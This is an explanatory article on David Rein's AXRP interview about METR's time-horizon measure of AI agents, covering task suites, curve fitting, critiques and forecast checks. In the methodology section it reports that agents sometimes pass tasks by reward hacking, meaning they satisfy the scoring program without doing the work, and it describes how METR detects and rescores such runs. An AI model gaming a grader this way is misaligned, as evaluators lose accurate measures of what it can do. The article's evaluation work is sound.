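# David Rein's AXRP interview on METR's time horizons and their extrapolation

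## The interview and what a time horizon is

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. David Rein, a researcher at METR, explained it in episode 47 of AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, in which Daniel Filan interviews researchers about their papers.

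Rein built ordinary benchmarks before he worked on time horizons. He is the first author of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the leading AI companies use as a test, and the lead author of HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which supplies most of the longer tasks behind the time horizon. He also co-wrote *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the measure. Beth Barnes, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, started METR with Paul Christiano in 2022 as ARC Evals. She spun it out under its present name in December 2023.

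Filan recorded the interview in late September 2025, and AXRP (2026) released the audio on January 2, 2026. When Rein says that models "currently" manage tasks of about two hours, he means as of September, when GPT-5 had the best result, at roughly two and a quarter hours. When the episode came out, Filan's description of it gave a figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

### The missing scale

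Rein starts with saturation, a familiar problem with benchmarks. Models do badly on a benchmark when it is released, but within a few years they do so well that researchers can no longer use it to distinguish between them. This can happen below 100%, because most benchmarks contain some faulty questions that limit how high a model can legitimately score. Researchers then build a harder benchmark, and the same thing happens again. Each benchmark therefore measures only a short period of progress, and nothing connects the measurements from one benchmark to the next.

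In 2019 a typical test for GPT-2 was LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. A few years later the tests asked for short Python programs, which were clearly harder, but no one could measure by how much. In their paper, Kwa and West also complain that benchmark builders often pick the items that current models fail. In a 2026 conversation that The Transcript Desk published as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Barnes and Rein argued that this produces misleading jumps later, since a task chosen because models are oddly bad at it is likely to show a sudden improvement once someone trains for it.

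Rein wanted a Y-axis that would work for models from GPT-2 to the present. Human working time is a candidate because every task takes a person some amount of time, whether it comes from a 2010s language test or a machine-learning laboratory. The idea had precedents, including Richard Ngo's proposal to rate general AI by the time horizon over which it outperforms most human experts at most tasks. Kwa and colleagues made the relation between task length and success measurable.

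### Definitions and examples

*Task length* is the time a person with relevant expertise needs to complete a task. METR looks for people who might plausibly encounter such tasks in their jobs, times them on most of the tasks and estimates the lengths of the rest. Rein says that timing random people would not be very useful, since they do not do this kind of work.

METR then has an AI agent (a model that acts in steps with tools) attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve *p*(*t*) for its chance of success on a task of length *t*. The *50% time horizon* is the length at which *p*(*t*) = 0.5. The *80% time horizon* is the length at which *p*(*t*) = 0.8, and in the original paper it was about a fifth as long. The *doubling time* is how long the horizon of the best available models takes to double. A horizon that starts at *H* and doubles every *D* months is *H* × 2^(*m*/*D*) after *m* months.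 With the paper's estimate of seven months for *D*, a two-hour horizon in late September 2025 implies one hour in February 2025 and half an hour in July 2024.

Rein gives examples of tasks from each part of the range. One of the shortest is a multiple-choice question about which of several files is likely to hold a password, where one is named something like "credentials". It takes a person a few seconds. GPT-2 could do it, though not by operating a computer. One way to score such a model is to compare the likelihoods it assigns to the possible answers.

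In a mid-range task, a person gets a CSV file (a plain-text table) of 50 or 100 rows and writes a script of 20 or 30 lines to process it. An experienced data scientist needs a few minutes, and a junior one perhaps 15 to 30. Rein first says models began succeeding at this in 2022, then counts back along the trend and settles on roughly GPT-4.

The hardest tasks take most of a working day or more. One, from METR's set of machine-learning research problems, RE-Bench, is to repair a neural network's scrambled embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs. Machine-learning engineers need about eight hours to do decently well on problems of this kind. Another task is to find a collision, two inputs with the same fingerprint, in an altered version of MD5, an old algorithm that reduces any file to a short fingerprint. Rein thinks METR only estimated how long this one takes.

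Kwa and colleagues list further examples:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies to run on graphics chips, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up |

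Nearly all of METR's tasks involve programming, as Filan remarks. Rein says this is because METR worries most about AI systems that are good at software, cybersecurity and AI research, and because a program can check the results automatically. His third reason, which he calls the "sketchiest", is that AI developers concentrate on these fields, so the measurements track what developers are trying to improve. He accepts that this focus may overstate what models can do in other fields.

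### What the number does not mean

A two-hour time horizon does not mean an agent can run unattended for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its results, explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person writes by trial and error. In a passage quoted by Latent Space, Anthropic put the median turn of its coding agent Claude Code at around 45 seconds, when METR's figure was near five hours.

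Repeating a task does not make it longer. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. METR means work whose steps depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), describes the horizon as the amount of *serial* human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate.

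The 50% is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance of success on each one. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kind of task they have can therefore predict the outcome much better than the 50% figure suggests.

The people METR times know their field but not the project, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. When METR tried its method on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An agent with a two-hour horizon might therefore only be able to do work that takes an insider some minutes. In the conversation with Barnes, Rein said it is almost certainly an overestimate to think that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do anything that takes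 someone 12 hours in their own job.

### Why time and not expertise

The usual way to show that one AI system is smarter than another is to show that it solves problems that fewer people can solve. Benchmarks accordingly moved from common-sense questions to doctoral-level science and then to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Rein helped build this series of benchmarks, but thinks it leaves something out. By September 2025, models could solve olympiad problems that very few people can, yet they still often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. A scale of expertise ranks such a system near the top and doesn't explain why it is so much less useful than an ordinary assistant. Rein therefore wants to remove the effect of expertise from the measurement. He speculates that if each task is given to people who already know the field, the time they take may be closer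 to a measure of what he calls agency, roughly the capacity to carry a piece of work through many steps.

Filan objects that the procedure can rate tasks of different difficulty as equal, because it times only people who already know how to do them. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes such people a couple of minutes. Solving a separable differential equation, a standard exercise in university calculus, may take about as long for those who know how, yet it seems harder. But Filan also suggests that the extra difficulty may be only background knowledge, which a machine can pick up.

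Rein more or less accepts the description but denies that it is a fault. He says difficulty in Filan's sense is real and worth measuring, but other benchmarks already measure it. His reply assumes that lack of knowledge is not what holds models back. Barnes defends that premise in The Transcript Desk's transcript, arguing that models already know whatever an expert could learn at university or from the public internet but lack what only an insider knows, so a qualified newcomer is the right person to compare them with. The premise is reasonable for calculus but fits some of METR's own tasks less well. Rein says the MD5 problem depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions, because the solver has to know which published attacks apply and how to adapt them. The time a human takes on such a task therefore still depends a good deal on expertise.

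In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critic on the forum LessWrong takes the objection further by comparing Claude Shannon, who took about five years to discover information theory, with Roald Amundsen, who took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. Measured by time, Amundsen's feat would be three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be hard to compute, hard to discover, or hard because other people resist, and the critic doubts that hours can measure all of these on one scale. One commenter replied that METR had reported an empirical regularity and had not deduced it from a theory of difficulty. That seems right. A regularity among software tasks can be useful without a theory, but it doesn't justify applying the number to polar exploration, and METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

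Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, criticizes the Y-axis. He argues that calling progress fast or slow requires a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, and that no measure of AI capability provides one. Hours are equal units of human time, but doubling the time horizon need not double anything except task length. The horizon therefore does not show whether going from one hour to two is as large an advance in ability as going from eight to sixteen.

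### Other scales of difficulty

Filan lists several scales that METR might have used instead: a rating from 1 to 10, years of education, the share of people who succeed, and Elo scores where agents can compete. Rein says METR has not tried them all. He expects ratings and success rates to follow expertise, which would lead back to the benchmarks he wanted to get away from. Success rates also depend heavily on who attempts the task. Filan replies that completion times do too, and Rein answers that a success carries more information than a failure. People fail because METR misjudged their experience, the equipment broke, or they got bored. Some may give up early to reach the next task sooner, since METR pays a bonus for each success. These are good reasons to distrust failure rates, but completion times still depend on who is chosen, as the gap between contractors and maintainers shows.

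Near the end, Filan suggests measuring tasks by the market price of getting them done, which would combine time and expertise. Rein recalls that METR tried something similar by grouping its tasks into more and less expensive kinds, but he does not remember the details. He argues against using price with an example from around 1940, when firms paid human computers to multiply ten-digit numbers. Anyone judging by the cost of that labour would have expected machines to need a very long time to take it over, but they did so soon afterwards. Tasks cost more when few people have the training to do them, but those tasks may still be easy for a machine.

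Some evidence supports him, though it is also awkward for him. OpenAI found that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, did not correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa lists this as a limitation of the time horizon, because price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and says he does not know the explanation.

In July 2026 Tom Cunningham and three colleagues proposed an "expenditure horizon" in a note for METR (2026). It is the budget at which a person's result catches up with an agent's when both spend the same amount on a problem with a continuous score. Dollars here measure the effort put in, including the cost of running experiments, rather than the difficulty of the task. They tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They estimated that people need very roughly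 $2,500 of labour for each further 1% of improvement, and that the agents' expenditure horizons lay between zero and $3,000. The method uses more information than a pass or a fail, but it needs a problem with smooth returns to effort, and it gives no figure once agents beat people at every budget. In a survey of such metrics for METR (2026), Cunningham writes that human-based measures like the time horizon are attractive because, if an agent's horizon were stable across tasks, one could predict its performance on a new task without testing it on that task.

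Rein's own intuition is closest to measuring a task by the number of actions it requires. This would fit a simple model in which every action carries some risk of a fatal mistake, so tasks that need more actions fail more often. Filan mentions a related idea from a reinforcement learning paper by his former colleague Cassidy Laidlaw. The method starts with an agent that acts at random, finds its best move assuming it will act at random afterwards, and then repeats the step on the improved agent. As Filan remembers it, the number of repetitions needed is a good predictor of how well deep reinforcement learning will do. The method works in environments with a defined reward, which much real work lacks.

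Rein calls action counts "problematic and mushy" for METR's tasks. Agents often write in one step what takes a person many, so it is not obvious whose actions to count. METR's attempts at the analysis yielded little, and by the end of the interview Rein is more pessimistic about it, though he may try again. If METR can still measure human time with confidence, he expects it to keep using the time horizon for the next two years and to adjust it with weights for other features of a task.

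## How METR measures a time horizon and where the number can go wrong

A time horizon depends on which tasks METR chooses, how it times people on them, and which curve it fits to the agents' results.

### From tasks to a curve

The original suite had 170 tasks. HCAST supplied 97 of them, from one minute to 30 hours long, and RE-Bench supplied seven. The other 66, which METR calls SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), were new tasks of one to 30 seconds, each a single step in a programmer's work.

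The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and security, where AI developers concentrate their efforts. In the AXRP interview, Rein suggests that if the methods developers use in these fields are general, extending them to other fields may mainly take commercial effort, but he says it is an open question how far they generalize.

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. The people attempting the tasks had about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to work as quickly as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one very slow person does not dominate. If three people take one, one and eight hours, the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes, but the geometric mean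 is two hours. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks themselves, and every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours.

METR first uses a small development set to choose a scaffold for a new model (the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step) and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, according to METR's results page; the original study used about eight runs. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and counts as a success or a failure. To succeed on an HCAST task with a graded score, the agent must reach the same target as the human baseliners. On RE-Bench, it must match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

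An agent can also pass by reward hacking, or satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. METR counts a run that passes without reward hacking as a success, even though the work may not be good enough for anyone to use. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

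The last step is a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length:

*p* = σ(*β*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task length, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *H*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is 0.5. The slope *β* determines how fast *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates *H* and *β* separately for each agent and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

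Kwa and colleagues estimated the margin of error by drawing 10,000 random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. Errors in different models' horizons tend to be correlated, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. The researchers are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model.

### GPT-5 as an example

METR's report on GPT-5 gave a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) relayed on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. These two numbers determine the whole curve. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so *β* × log₂(137/25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which gives a *β* of about 0.57. At 99% the odds are 99 to 1, which requires halving the task length about eight times, from 137 minutes to half a minute.

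METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. The results would also depend heavily on choices of method and on any broken tasks in the suite. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent cannot do better than 99%.

For GPT-5, the 99% horizon is more sensitive to the fitted slope than the 80% horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's published runs, fitted a steeper curve for GPT-5, equivalent to a *β* of about 0.77 in the formula above. With the same 50% horizon, that slope would put the 80% horizon at 39 minutes, about 50% longer than with the shallower slope, and the 99% horizon at just over two minutes, more than four times as long.

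The 80% horizon is also less reliable than it looks. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit high and low success rates separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at anything. Kwa writes in his note for METR on the measure's limitations that the 80% horizon was something of an afterthought, a check on the 50% trend. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. In that model, the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it is defined for a typical task of a given length or a randomly chosen one.

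### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. Its success rate is then

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*H*)

and the 50% horizon *H* works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so being able to do one day's work does not mean it can do two. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

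For GPT-5, this model and METR's curve give different task lengths everywhere except at 50%:

| Chance of success | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | half a minute | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 25% | 8.8 hours | 4.6 hours |

Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one parameter instead of two. Rein likes the idea, which matches his intuition that tasks are hard because of the number of actions they require. He says METR tried several curves and the logistic one fitted better. But the data combine different kinds of task, so he is unsure how much a better fit should count against a simpler model.

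In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that an agent's failure rate probably declines as a task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. By then other researchers had fitted Weibull curves, *p* = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*), where *s* sets the time scale. A *κ* of 1 means a constant failure rate and a lower *κ* means a declining one. Fergus Hamilton found a *κ* of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models.

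Zhao argues that the curve cannot support this conclusion because it mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. It will complete 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 58% at one hour would give only 34% and 12% at the longer lengths. The agent seems to become steadier as it works, even though its failure rate is constant within each task, because nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easy kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao goes further and proves that a logistic or Weibull curve, however precisely measured, can never rule out a failure rate that *rises* within each task.

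METR's tasks do differ in this way, as GPT-5's consistent successes and failures near its horizon suggest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that a model's repeated runs on the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases. METR's curves would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of what looks like a 50% chance of failure therefore comes from differences between tasks rather than luck in individual runs.

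Repeated runs can provide some of the missing information, because a task is equally difficult on every run. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally tricky two-hour task. The curve for succeeding twice is then the curve for succeeding once, shifted by exactly one doubling of task length. The shift would be larger if the failure rate declined and smaller if it rose.

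Zhao found no model with a shift clearly above one doubling. In METR's first data release, the shift was clearly below one doubling for all five leading models when Zhao compared runs from separate batches. In the second release, the result depended on where the human times came from. On tasks with measured times, none of the ten leading models had a shift clearly below one doubling.

All of this rests on assumptions that Zhao could not check, such as that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. Even a rising failure rate might not mean that errors build up during a task, because longer tasks may be harder per minute. To find out, researchers would have to run agents on the same task cut to several lengths. Ord's half-life is still useful as a simple baseline, but METR's data do not establish how agents fail during a task.

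### Failed human attempts

METR discards the times of people who fail. On the longer tasks, from HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of the 558 human baselines succeeded. If only the fastest people finish a hard task before the others give up, the task will seem shorter than it is for most people who try it.

Rein defends leaving out failed attempts because he considers a failure weaker evidence about a task than a success. He would still like to use the failures, and suggests survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a study ends before they know every patient's outcome. If someone gives up after three hours, METR knows only that they would have needed longer. Rein thinks METR would need more people per task to use this information well.

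ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failures, using METR's published data. This increased task lengths and raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, which is between a third and just over half of one doubling. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, since making all tasks longer by the same proportion does not affect the growth rate. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons much more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

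ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would affect the growth rate, because only METR has the data. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, it underestimated the length of those tasks more than the length of easy ones. It would then have underestimated the time horizons of recent models more than those of earlier models, and true progress would be faster than the measured trend.

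Human failure rates can also serve as a standard for the agents. Ord reads METR's graph of human results as showing about 50% success at an hour and a half, so by METR's own definition its baseliners had a shorter time horizon than GPT-5. The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines an alternative horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the human baseliners. This horizon grows several times faster than METR's, but it depends entirely on the failure rates that Rein distrusts. Baseliners who quit out of boredom or to get to the next paid task would make the models look better. The alternative horizon is also the point where two gently sloping curves cross, so a small error in either curve moves it a lot.

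### Is a doubling always the same size?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from its length and the models' results, and allowed the effect of a doubling to vary with task length where that fit the data better.

Difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their corrected horizons lie outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. On tasks not used in the fitting, the new curves predicted success better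 than a logistic baseline by all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures.

This partly supports Lewis's complaint that hours are not equal units of ability. However, Nguyen and Fithian also computed an ability score for each model that does not have to be expressed in human time, and after rescaling, these scores almost match METR's original horizons. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that there may be further flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than those in the suite.

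### Too few long tasks

The main practical problem is a lack of long tasks. The LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier results and on other datasets. That is a fair defence of the trend, but it does little to show that the horizon measured for any one model is accurate.

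In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old ones had confusing instructions, had faulty scoring or allowed reward hacking. The total rose to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and less to the evaluation software it switched to at the same time. The revised estimates imply somewhat faster growth since 2023. Most of the new values were within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were very wide. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate before TH1.1 and still 2.3 times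 the estimate with it.

Better models soon made the problem worse. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, discussed this result in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* in March 2026 and did not take the specific number literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it noted on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

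When a model solves nearly every task, the fitted curve crosses 50% at lengths for which there are few tasks, so small choices in the analysis begin to matter. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected one such error. Its regression penalized large values of *β*, a common way to keep estimates stable, and METR (2026) explains in a research note that this had made all the curves slightly too flat. For the strongest models, the flatter curves reached 50% at longer task lengths, so their 50% horizons were too long. The weakest models tended to get 50% horizons that were too short, and 80% horizons were generally too short as well. METR reports in the same note that the correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

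More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. Rein puts the cost of the HCAST baselines at tens of thousands of dollars at least, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. When he spoke, creating the tasks was still harder and more expensive than timing people on them, but he expected baselines to become the larger expense eventually. Longer tasks need more specialized people, who charge more and fail more often. A month of work is about 167 hours. If half of all attempts fail, and failed attempts last as long as successful ones, METR would need about 1,000 hours of expert labour to get three successful completion times for one month-long task, which is two-fifths of all the hours that went into the original study.

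Rein mentions some cheaper options, such as collecting tasks from work people have already done, or having language models or human reviewers judge the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next suite, TH2, in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite.

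## Extrapolating the trend and checking Rein's projection

To find how fast time horizons are growing, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The fit includes only models that were the best when released, which were 17 of the 33 that METR had measured on its first suite by January 2026. Rein says the others make different trade-offs, such as being faster but weaker. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it takes *D* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀) months to grow from *H*₀ to *H*.

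### Seven months or four

As Rein remembers it in the AXRP interview, Ben West drew the first version of METR's time-horizon graph in December 2024, using only that year's models, and their horizons doubled about every four months. The researchers then added models from 2019 onwards to see whether the trend went further back, and the doubling time for the whole period was about seven months.

Filan asks whether growth has become *superexponential*, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before, because reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, lie a little above the seven-month line. Rein says METR still doesn't really know. His best guess, with very low confidence, is that growth is still exponential but horizons now double every four months. The four-month rate had been a much better guide to the models released since March 2025. But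 he calls it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate lines to parts of a set of 10 or 15 points.

The choice makes a large difference to forecasts. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, a 40-hour horizon is 4.1 doublings away and a 167-hour horizon is 6.2 doublings away:

| Time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | January 2028 | December 2026 |
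| 167 hours (a working month) | March 2029 | September 2027 |

With its larger suite, TH1.1, METR recalculated the doubling times in January 2026. It gave confidence intervals for some of them:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The TH1.1 doubling times are equivalent to 6.4, 4.3 and 2.9 months, which would multiply the horizon by 3.6, 7 and 17 respectively over a year. The doubling time since 2019 combines the two suites, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

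For models since 2023, the TH1.1 interval runs from 3.5 to 5.3 months, which includes Rein's four months and excludes seven. The fastest rates are less certain because they come from the fewest models, and METR gives no intervals for them. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. Both are longer than the 109 days METR found for the two years together on the same suite. Estimates over such short periods depend heavily on the choice of models and start date.

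Some of the speed-up could also come from the time-horizon scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, and the best models crossed that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Those doublings may have required less progress than others. But growth was still fast afterwards. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

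### How the projection turned out

Near the end of the interview, Rein works out what a four-month doubling time would mean: four hours by the end of 2025, eight hours by spring 2026 and 16 hours by autumn. The seven-month rate, also starting from GPT-5, gives lower figures:

| Date | Rein's projection | Seven-month trend | What METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 4 hours | 3.7 hours | Claude Opus 4.5: 4 hours 49 minutes |
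| Spring 2026 | 8 hours | 5 hours | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours, already in February |
| Autumn 2026 | 16 hours | 9 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, in May: no reliable figure above 16 hours |

The two rates still gave similar projections for the end of 2025, so the result for that date doesn't help much in deciding which rate is right. By February 2026 the projections had diverged, and Claude Opus 4.6 was already above the figure Rein gave for spring. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The best models had probably reached Rein's autumn figure by then, months early, but METR could no longer use the suite to measure how far they had passed it.

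The four-month projection should start higher on the new task suite, TH1.1, where GPT-5's horizon is 3 hours and 34 minutes. From there, it gives about 6.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and 10 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early February. Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon was shorter than projected, at 5 hours and 20 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6's was longer, at about 12 hours.

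Growth between any two models is also a poor guide to the trend. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 3.3 months by the old suite's estimates and every six months by the new suite's. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled about every 3.4 months by the new suite's estimates. Rein's guess was therefore close, and if anything slightly too slow. Claude Opus 4.6 alone would not prove this, since its very wide confidence interval still includes the 6.5 hours that the seven-month trend from GPT-5's new estimate gives for February. The fit to all the models since 2023 is better evidence.

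If the forecast starts from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 instead of from GPT-5, the horizon reaches 40 hours in February 2027 at the slower doubling time of seven months, which is 11 months earlier. With a four-month doubling time, it reaches 40 hours in September 2026.

Cotra made a more formal forecast, which was less accurate. On January 14, 2026, her median for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. Growth at the rate since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, would have given somewhat under 20 hours. She went higher because recent growth might have been faster. A four-month doubling time would have given about 50 hours, which is above her 80th percentile.

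By March 5 Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, though not perfectly. Both are very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the time horizon on METR's kind of software task would be over 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. Getting there from 12 hours in February requires a doubling time of about three and a half months or less.

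Kinniment and colleagues said in their November 20, 2026 report on TH2 that model capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, with the clearest gains on *verifiable tasks*, whose success a program can check automatically. In one of the open-ended tasks, models design an AI evaluation that METR's researchers then judge.

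METR has only estimates of how long the longest tasks take humans, and these could distort the trend. If people tend to underestimate long projects by more than short ones, true growth is faster than METR's graph shows.

### Could growth be faster than exponential?

METR found that the exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. But the comparison ended with models from March 2025, so it left out most of the models that raise the question. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. Without such a sign, small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

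A mild acceleration would be hard to detect. Suppose the first doubling after GPT-5 takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would reach 40 hours after about 14 months, compared with 16.5 months if every doubling took four. At 14 months, the steady trend would be at 26 hours. That is a difference of a factor of 1.5, while the upper limit of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is 12 times its lower limit. The two curves are even closer earlier on, with the steady one at eight and a half hours when the faster one reaches nine.

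In the long run, though, the two projections differ greatly. The shrinking doubling times add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in December 2028. With steady doubling, it would be about 2,300 hours by then, or a little over a year of full-time work.

Cotra describes how something like an infinite horizon might happen. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide between people. A month's work is easier to divide, and companies almost always split projects that take years of labour into smaller pieces. If every long project were a collection of shorter ones, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage the work and others would do the pieces, relying on good records instead of any one agent's memory of the whole project.

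Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a large project rely on a shared understanding that their task lists don't capture, and dividing a six-month project precisely enough that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But she expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than people would. One of her colleagues suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. If a team can finish a task much sooner than one person can, the number of hours one person would need overstates the task's difficulty.

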